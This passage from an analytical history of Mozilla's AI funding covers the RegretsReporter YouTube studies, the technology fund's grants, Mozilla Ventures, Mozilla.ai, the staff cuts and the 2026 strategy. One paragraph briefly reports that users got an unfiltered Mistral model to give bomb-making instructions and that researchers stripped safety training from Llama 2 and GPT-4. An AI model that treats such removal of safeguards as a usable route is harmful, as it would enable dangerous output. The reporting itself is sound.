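CrossOver studied recommendations on platforms including YouTube, Twitter, Google News and Reddit. Like the TikTok Observatory, it used simulated users, which it ran from small monitoring devices in volunteers' homes. Where a platform offered an API, the team compared the API's data with what the devices had recorded, to check whether the official data matched what people saw. The method's weakness, as with simulation generally, is that a device has no real person's viewing history.

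After a pilot in Belgium, Check First planned to add 14 devices in seven French-speaking countries, among them Mali, Senegal and Canada. Its first subjects included Russian influence, energy costs and the war in Ukraine. In July 2023 Mozilla published a profile of the team's work on disinformation, but CrossOver has left a much smaller public record since then than the incident database.

### RegretsReporter, Mozilla's own investigation

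The fund paid others to build audit tools, but Mozilla's advocacy staff had also built one themselves, called RegretsReporter. It grew out of a campaign about YouTube's recommendations that began in 2019, the year Mozilla gave a fellowship to Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer who was investigating them (dates from Mozilla's *YouTube*). RegretsReporter was an extension for the Firefox and Chrome browsers, released in September 2020. Volunteers who regretted watching a video could report it, say why, and choose to share up to five pages they had visited on the way to it. The extension also counted how many videos each volunteer watched, so Mozilla could calculate rates.

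Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) is based on 3,362 reports from 91 countries, sent by 1,662 of its 37,380 volunteers. YouTube had recommended 71 per cent of the reported videos, and volunteers were 40 per cent more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for. The rate of regrets was 60 per cent higher in countries where English is not a primary language. Research assistants at the University of Exeter reviewed about a third of the reports. From their judgements, Mozilla estimated that 12.2 per cent of the reported videos should not have been on YouTube, or should not have been recommended, under YouTube's own rules.

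Fortune (2021) criticised the small sample and the loose definition of a regret, which Mozilla had deliberately left open. Tubefilter (2021) reported the journalist Casey Newton's objection that recommendations account for most viewing and so should account for most regrets. This is a good objection to the 71 per cent figure, since the report puts recommendations at about 70 per cent of viewing time. It does not affect the comparison with searched videos, which uses rates. However, people who install a tool for reporting bad recommendations may be more willing to report those than bad videos they found by searching. Mozilla acknowledged biases in who took part and what they reported, and said that the study could not explain why YouTube recommended any given video, so the report's heading "The algorithm is the problem" claims more than the study can support.

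The second study, published in September 2022, was an experiment. Mozilla added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube and randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups. In four groups, the button sent YouTube a different kind of feedback: a dislike, "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel", or a request to remove the video from the viewing history. In the fifth, the button did nothing, and the sixth group had no button. Researchers measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the ones people had rejected. They reviewed 40,000 pairs of videos, according to Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed*, and used a machine learning model to judge similarity across almost 568 million recommendations to 22,722 participants.

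The Independent's *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ button has minimal impact on algorithm, researchers say* reported that unwanted recommendations fell by 43 per cent with "Don't recommend channel", 29 per cent with removal from the watch history, 12 per cent with dislikes and 11 per cent with "Not interested". The placebo group makes these results far stronger evidence than the 2021 study. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* fairly described the effect as real but meagre.

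Mozilla used the research to argue for access to platforms' data under the EU's Digital Services Act. Mozilla says it advised the policymakers who drafted the law and pressed them to include civil society researchers. Article 40(12) requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data, and in September 2023 YouTube announced that it would do so. Mozilla credited the people who had donated data or signed petitions. The 2021 report notes that the European Commission had already proposed rules on data access, so RegretsReporter cannot have been the origin of the idea. It may have helped keep civil society groups eligible for access, but Mozilla is the only source for its influence.

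The question of user control remains legally unsettled. In March 2026, EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, filed a complaint in Belgium alleging that YouTube uses deceptive design to steer people towards recommendations based on profiling (EDRi, 2026).

RegretsReporter produced findings about real people's use of YouTube and a campaign to present them to lawmakers. It needed tens of thousands of volunteers, more than most teams with $50,000 could recruit. The funded tools gave other investigators methods to apply to other platforms, landlords and employers. RegretsReporter's code and dataset are also open, but Mozilla built them around YouTube.

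### AI and environmental justice in 2024

In its third year the fund moved from auditing to AI's effects on the environment. Environmental harm was one of the white paper's challenges but had no outcome of its own, and Mozilla's reasons for the new theme came from outside the paper. In its call for proposals, Mozilla cited the climate emergency, evidence of AI's large use of energy and water, and the likelihood that poorer countries and indigenous communities would suffer most. It also asked whether AI could help protect the environment. Mozilla had explored the subject in 2022 with the Ford Foundation and Ariadne, a network of funders, and it thanked two of its senior fellows, Bogdana Rakova and Lori Regattieri, for advice on the call. Because the field was new, Mozilla would consider projects at an earlier stage than usual.

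Mozilla (2024) announced ten projects in February. Two dealt with the energy that computing consumes:

- CodeCarbon, from France, estimates the emissions of a computer program.
- Zeus, from the US, measures the energy that graphics processors use in machine learning and adjusts settings to reduce it.

The other eight applied AI or data to environmental problems:

- MethaneMapper traces methane leaks from aerial images.
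- Amazon Mining Watch finds gold mines in satellite images.
- Sand Mining Watch maps sand mining along rivers, starting in India.
- Public Utility Data Liberation cleans and publishes three decades of US energy data.
- Fernanda Carlés forecasts air quality in Asunción, Paraguay.
- AirQo, in Uganda, estimates air pollution in African cities.
- A Kenyan team maps the ecology around the site of a proposed nuclear reactor.
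- A US and Kenyan team sends AI-generated text messages about forest conservation to the Mau indigenous community.

CodeCarbon is a software package that estimates the electricity a computer's processors and memory use while a program runs, then multiplies it by the carbon intensity of the local grid, which is the emissions per unit of electricity. A training run that uses 100 kilowatt-hours causes 5 kilograms of emissions on a grid that emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, and 50 kilograms on one that emits 500. A developer can therefore reduce emissions by moving the work to a grid with lower carbon intensity, as well as by shortening it. The estimate excludes emissions from manufacturing the hardware.

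AirQo set out to estimate fine particles (PM2.5) in seven African cities, including Lagos, Accra and Nairobi. Ground monitors measure these particles well but are scarce. Satellites cover wide areas, but they measure how much light the particles block through the whole column of air, not what people breathe at street level. AirQo planned to train models that link the two kinds of measurement and to check the estimates against ground monitors. In March 2024 it opened a public competition to improve such predictions, and it shared the results in June.

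Only two of the ten projects in 2024 measured or reduced computing's own footprint, so most of the money went to a different problem from the one in the white paper. The cohort did widen the fund's geographic reach, as five of its projects were at least partly based in Africa, South America or India, whereas all eight projects in 2023 were based in the United States or Europe.

### The three-year total and the missing results

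The 2024 call gave the total pool as $300,000, but Mozilla awarded $50,000 to each of the ten projects, or $500,000.

| Year | Awards | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 | $233,390 |
| 2023 | 8 | $400,000 |
| 2024 | 10 | $500,000 |
| Total | 23 | $1,133,390 |

Strictly, these were 23 awards to 22 lead teams, because Tracking Exposed received one for the TikTok Observatory and another for AI Forensics.

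In August 2024 Jayasuriya promised that later impact reports would cover the results from 2023 onwards. No such report appears to have followed by December 2026. The available information is scattered across mid-2023 profiles of Check First, AI Forensics and Zeno, and news of AirQo's competition.

In a review of its work in 2023, Mozilla's *Sustaining* (2024) says that 80 per cent of the fund's projects became more sustainable and 80 per cent expanded their infrastructure and maintenance. These figures are probably repeated from 2022, when four of five teams reported each improvement. They cannot describe the whole 2023 cohort of eight projects, because 80 per cent of eight is 6.4.

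### The funding principles of November 2023

Between the fund's second and third cohorts, Mozilla published ten principles for other funders of AI work. Mozilla (2023) presented them as lessons from five years and $75 million of grantmaking, but reported "over $20 million in grants" in the same announcement. The larger figure probably includes programmes and advocacy. By then the fund had awarded $633,390, about 3 per cent of $20 million.

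The principles, set out by Alotta, Byrd and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy AI Funding Principles*, are:

1. Recognise that people determine whether AI helps or harms.
2. Approach AI through your institution's own values.
3. Assume that AI affects the social justice issues you already work on.
4. Be geographically specific.
5. Collaborate with other funders.
6. Invest for the long term.
7. Look for expertise among the people AI affects.
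8. Make sure the building blocks of AI are open source.
9. Make big bets, and accept that many will fail.
10. Fund flexibly.

The fund followed the eighth most closely, since it required an open licence for every project. Countering Tenant Screening was the example for the third, and the TikTok Observatory for the ninth. The fund took rather small risks, however, because it usually awarded at most $50,000 and preferred projects with working prototypes.

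The record on geography and local expertise is mixed. The 2024 call especially invited applicants from the communities most affected by climate change, but it required applications and final reports in English. It also scheduled the monthly meetings in US Pacific hours, so a 9 a.m. meeting in California would begin at 7 p.m. in Uganda.

The fund departed furthest from the sixth and tenth principles. Alotta and colleagues recommend general operating support, which an organisation may spend as it sees fit, and contrast it with the project-based grants that technical funders usually make. The fund made project-based grants, each supporting a named project for 12 months, though teams could spend them on maintenance and repaying technical debt, which the principles also favour. The theme changed every year, so a team that had done well on auditing in 2023 could not expect the 2024 call to suit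 its work.

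## Mozilla Ventures, Mozilla.ai and Mozilla's strategy up to 2026

While the technology fund was making grants, Mozilla created Mozilla Ventures, which invests in startups, and Mozilla.ai, a company that builds open source AI. Both were meant to earn money as well as do good. Mozilla initially committed $65 million to them, about 57 times what the technology fund awarded in three years.

### Mozilla Ventures

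Mozilla (2022) announced Mozilla Ventures on 2 November 2022 with an initial $35 million. A venture fund buys shares in young companies and makes money if some of them grow or a larger company buys them. Mozilla Ventures invests from the seed stage, often a company's first outside money, up to series A, usually its first large funding round. A company must advance at least one value, such as privacy or transparency, from the Mozilla Manifesto, the organisation's principles for the internet. It must also have "big potential for commercial success", though the announcement gives no target rate of return.

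Explaining the new fund, Surman traced the idea to an earlier pilot for startups. Hundreds of founders had come forward, and many struggled to find investors who shared their aims. Ventures was meant to fill that gap. This aim corresponds to outcome 2.3 of the white paper (entrepreneurs and investors back alternative business models), and the money counts towards outcome 1.4, on growing investment in trustworthy AI.

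Surman hoped to back, among others, companies that help developers detect and reduce bias, the subject of the technology fund's first year. None of the first three companies the venture fund backed did this. Secure AI Labs protects patient data in medical research, Block Party helps people who face online harassment, and heylogin manages passwords for businesses. Axios' *Mozilla launches $35 million venture fund* (2022) presented the launch as part of a search for revenue beyond Firefox.

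By February 2024, according to Surman and colleagues, Ventures had invested $4 million in startups focused on trustworthy AI. These included Fiddler AI, which sells tools for monitoring and explaining models, and Themis AI, whose software estimates the uncertainty in a model's output. Ventures added ten companies in 2025, and Mozilla's *What we're building* says the portfolio has more than 50.

### Mozilla.ai

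Mozilla (2023) announced Mozilla.ai on 22 March 2023 with an initial $30 million. The company's early aims were to build tools that make generative AI safer and more transparent, and recommendation systems that do not misinform people or harm their well-being. These recommendation systems would have offered an alternative to those that RegretsReporter and the TikTok Observatory had investigated.

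The company has changed direction several times since. It began with methods for evaluating and fine-tuning language models (training them further for a particular task). It then built Lumigator, which Mozilla's *Building a balanced portfolio* describes as a tool for comparing models on a developer's own data. In 2025, the year John Dickerson became chief executive, it released libraries that make it easier to change suppliers. One of them, any-llm, lets a developer switch from one company's language model to another's by editing a single setting.

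By October 2026 Mozilla.ai had two main products, both described on its home page, *We’re building a future where AI works for you*. Otari lets an engineering team direct requests to different language models, control the cost and secure the traffic, and the team can run it on its own servers. Octonous carries out office tasks across a person's connected apps, and the person can review each action before it runs. The company also offers llamafile, which packages a language model as a single file that runs on an ordinary computer. The page does not list Lumigator or any recommendation system among the products.

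Most of these tools are building blocks in the sense of outcome 2.1. Octonous also serves the white paper's principle of agency, because the user keeps control of what it does. The table compares the two bodies with the technology fund, and its last row is an interpretation.

| | Technology fund | Mozilla Ventures | Mozilla.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Teams with open source projects | Startups, from seed to series A | One company within the Mozilla group |
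| Kind of money | Grants | Purchase of shares | Founding investment |
| Size | Up to $50,000 per award; $300,000 to $500,000 a year | $35 million initially | $30 million initially |
| Expected return | Open source software, but no money | Profit on the shares and progress on Manifesto values | Revenue from products and a stronger open source ecosystem |
| Main outcomes served | 2.1 building blocks; 4.3 data for regulators | 1.4 investment; 2.3 business models | 2.1 building blocks |

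### Whether grants led to companies

Neither launch announcement describes a path for projects through all three, though a grant could have paid for early work, Ventures could have invested once the team had formed a company, and Mozilla.ai could have built on the code. No project from the technology fund appears to have received money from Ventures. Mozilla names 17 companies that Ventures has backed in its announcements, reports and strategy wiki, and none of them led a project supported by the fund. More than 30 other companies in the portfolio remain unchecked, but many of the fund's recipients were non-profits, university groups or individuals, with no shares to sell.

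Mozilla.ai did use one funded project from the 2023 cohort, Evaluation Harness. EleutherAI, an open research group, began developing the software in 2020 after OpenAI published test results for GPT-3 without the code behind them. The harness runs a model on any of hundreds of standard tests in the same way each time, so developers can compare their scores with other people's. *LM Buddy*, an early Mozilla.ai library, used the harness for its evaluation jobs. Mozilla.ai's staff also improved the harness. The company's blog post *Open Source in the Age of LLMs* (2024) lists their changes, one of which let developers test models running on their own servers.

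The grant had little to do with this. Mozilla Foundation's *Evaluation Harness is setting the benchmark for auditing large language models* (2023) notes that Google and Microsoft had already used the harness in papers. The award paid for a dataset of summaries in ten languages, some written by people and some by machines. Researchers often tested a model's Swahili by translating an English test into Swahili and back, then scoring the model in English, which misses much of what is particular to Swahili. The new dataset was meant to allow better tests, but LM Buddy did not depend on it.

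### The 2024 update to the white paper

Surman and colleagues published their update to the white paper on 22 February 2024. The main change was the greater importance they gave to open source, which in 2020 had been one means among several. They now considered open source and broad access to the market "key ingredients" of both agency and accountability.

They argued that AI had become more closed and concentrated since 2020. Leading companies had stopped publishing their research and started selling access to their models, while large technology firms invested in newer companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. This was hard to reverse because training a model like GPT-4 took thousands of graphics processors, which could cost $30,000 each. Open models would let smaller companies compete and let outsiders inspect the models they used.

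One objection to open models is that criminals can use them too. Surman and colleagues gave an example: the French company Mistral had released a model without content filters, and users got it to produce instructions for making bombs. They replied that people can also abuse closed models. Their reading list includes a study supporting each point. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's openly available Llama 2 in one and from OpenAI's closed GPT-4 in the other. However, the comparison omits that a company can cut off a customer who misuses a closed model but cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

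The update acknowledges that no wave of mainstream alternative consumer products had emerged. It is more positive about regulation, citing the EU's AI Act. It reviews the four broad areas of the 2020 plan but does not score the sixteen short-term outcomes, so readers cannot tell which ones had advanced.

The main text of this account mentions the technology fund only once, as one of several programmes that shared $1.3 million of technical funding in 2023. The fund's $400,000 was about 31 per cent of that total. A two-sentence entry in the appendix names Countering Tenant Screening as a notable project. Surman and colleagues promised to expand investment in startups and "thoughtful grantmaking".

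### Staff cuts and a pause in grants

In early November 2024 the Mozilla Foundation confirmed that it was cutting 30 per cent of its staff. Its spokesman, Brandon Borrman, would not give a number, but TechRadar's *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30% of staff, ends advocacy work* estimated that the cuts affected about 36 of a possible 120 people. Silicon Republic's *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure* (2024) quoted his explanation that the foundation wanted to "increase agility and impact", which meant ending some of its long-standing work. He also blamed a "relentless onslaught of change", without saying which changes he meant.

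SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla’s open internet advocacy efforts falter* (2024) reported that the foundation was shutting down its advocacy programmes completely. Borrman disputed this. Engadget's *Mozilla Foundation cuts 30 percent of its staff* (2024) reported that the separate advocacy division would close, but that he called advocacy "a central tenet" of the foundation's work and said the foundation was reconsidering its approach. The closure mattered for auditing because advocacy staff had built RegretsReporter. Only nine months earlier, Surman and colleagues had written that Mozilla was expanding its crowdsourced research into TikTok's recommendations.

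DIGIT, a technology news site, accused Mozilla's executives of sacrificing activism to business goals. By then, the foundation and its subsidiaries had reported more than $1.2 billion in financial assets for 2022. Mozilla's general defence of its priorities is that it needs successful businesses to sustain its mission. *Investing in a rebel alliance* explains that the companies' profits can support the non-profit, and that Mozilla has put $125 million into philanthropic programmes since 2020. Mozilla also has reason to save, since it depends on search for most of its revenue, but its reserves had reached about $1.4 billion by the time of *Investing in a rebel alliance*. Since the technology fund's awards never exceeded $500,000 a year, a change of priorities is a more likely explanation for an end to the fund than a shortage of money.

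The Mozilla Foundation had meanwhile paused new grant programmes. On its *What We Fund* page, it said that it was developing a new strategy, hoped to share more in 2025, and was not accepting applications. It said future grants would still support people who maintain open source software, with more mentoring and longer-term help. The notice does not link the pause to the staff cuts. It was still online in August 2026, well after the foundation had started a new programme, so it does not reliably show when the pause ended.

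The technology fund appears to have made no awards since its 2024 cohort, which Mozilla Foundation's *These Mozilla awardees are building open-source AI tools* (2024) announced on 5 February 2024. Mozilla's list of past awards ends with that cohort. The list is incomplete, omitting Zeno and Sand Mining Watch, but the fund's main page also still presented the 2024 theme as "this year" in June 2026. Mozilla seems to have let the fund lapse without announcing its closure.

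### The Incubator

On 6 November 2025, the foundation launched a successor, an Incubator for technology that is past the prototype stage but has no secure future. Mozilla Foundation's *Good tech needs more runway* (2025) lists the first four teams. Three had been in the technology fund's 2024 cohort: CodeCarbon, MethaneMapper and the air quality project in Asunción. The fourth, Fundación Vía Libre in Argentina, makes EDIA, a tool that lets people without technical training look for bias in language models.

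The Incubator corrects two weaknesses of the technology fund. The fund had no regular second stage, but Incubator teams can move from a "Build" track to a "Sustain" track with more money and individual support. The Mozilla Foundation also promises to introduce teams to other foundations and to investors who share their aims. The Incubator is the closest Mozilla has come to a path from grant to company, although it does not promise money from Ventures.

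The second round, on AI and democracy, has a budget of $1 million. Ten projects receive $50,000 each, the technology fund's old maximum, and two of them will later receive another $250,000 each. Mozilla Foundation's *Democracy x AI Cohort* reports 1,073 applications from 114 countries, so fewer than one in a hundred succeeded. About 44 per cent of the applications were about trust in institutions and their accountability. The auditing and governance of AI systems, the kind of work the technology fund had supported in 2023, was among the most competitive subjects.

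### The strategy for 2026 to 2028

In June 2025 Mozilla completed a three-year strategy for the whole organisation, with the ambition of "doing for AI what we did for the web" (Mozilla, 2025). It has three parts: open source tools for developers, consumer products people can trust, and public-interest AI that markets neglect. Mozilla.ai is to become "a focal point" of open source AI, while Ventures invests in young companies and acts as "radar" for the rest of the organisation.

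Mozilla judges its investments by a "double bottom line" of mission and money. Its targets for 2028 include:

- Every operating organisation in the group has at least one leading AI product that advances the Manifesto. The starting figure was 40 per cent.
- Revenue from sources other than search grows by 20 per cent a year, from about $90 million in 2025. Three years of such growth would bring it to about $156 million.
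- At least three organisations in the group each earn more than $25 million a year from outside. Only one did so in 2025.

These targets are much easier to check than the sixteen outcomes in the 2020 white paper. But they measure Mozilla's own products and income, while the outcomes described changes in the wider world. Mozilla could meet all three targets without making any other company's AI more trustworthy.

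In its strategy, Mozilla admitted to a "mixed track record" of turning ideas into results and acknowledged that it was not yet a significant player in open source AI. The strategy also depends on other organisations' models. Mozilla said the strategy would be "obsolete" if large American and Chinese companies stopped releasing open models and no public alternative appeared. That had not happened by late 2026, when Mistral and Amazon were among the companies still releasing models for anyone to download.

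Mozilla expected to spend about $650 million in 2026, roughly 80 per cent of it on core products such as Firefox and the email program Thunderbird. The remaining 20 per cent, about $130 million, was for trustworthy open source AI, which covers product features, startups, grants and fellowships. The $1 million democracy round is less than 1 per cent of that $130 million.

Mozilla's largest recent commitment to the open source part of the plan is with Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The two became partners in March 2026, and on 17 September they announced a project to build a ready-made AI package that an organisation can run on its own machines. Mozilla gave the example of a small manufacturer whose staff could search manuals and draft reports without sending company data to an outside provider. The project is meant to produce a published standard, so that users can replace any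 component with a better one, and a working version that follows the standard. Mozilla put in an initial $5 million. Its announcement doesn't specify the currency, but McLauchlan (2026), in *Mila and Mozilla announce plans to build open-source AI for businesses*, reported the sum in Canadian dollars. The computing company Hypertec added another million Canadian dollars, and the Canadian government supported the project. Mozilla and Mila expected to publish working standards within six months of the announcement, so there was little to judge by December 2026.

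### Auditing and accountability since 2025

None of the strategy's three parts is about auditing other companies' AI. Accountability still appears, but mainly as a benefit that Mozilla expects from openness, as in the framework for open source AI that Surman presented in August 2026. According to Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, work on the framework began in 2024, when Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 40 researchers, developers and policy experts. The resulting paper appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing journal.

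The framework treats openness as a matter of degree and deliberately recommends no single level. It divides an AI system into parts, including the training data, the code, the documentation and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and considers how open each one is. This is useful to auditors. If a company publishes a model's weights but not its training data, outsiders can test how the model behaves but cannot search the data for hateful content as Birhane did with LAION. The framework also treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its safeguards and the setting in which people use it, so inspecting the model alone is not enough to judge safety.

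Such a framework helps most where a developer is willing to disclose something. The technology fund's auditing projects often dealt with companies unwilling to do so, such as TikTok and firms that screen tenants for landlords. Mozilla's newer tools do little to help in those cases. Otari gives a business control over the models it uses, and any-guardrail makes it easier to switch between models that check an AI system for unsafe content. Both help people who build or buy AI, but they give tenants, journalists and regulators no new evidence.

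Ventures still invests in evaluation. Mozilla Ventures' *Fiddler raises $30M Series C* reports new funding for Fiddler and introduces Galtea, a company that helps developers test AI agents before release. Their customers are usually the businesses responsible for the AI, and those businesses can decide what to test and whether to publish the results. Independent scrutiny now depends more on the Incubator, where EDIA is the clearest example and Birhane is an adviser.
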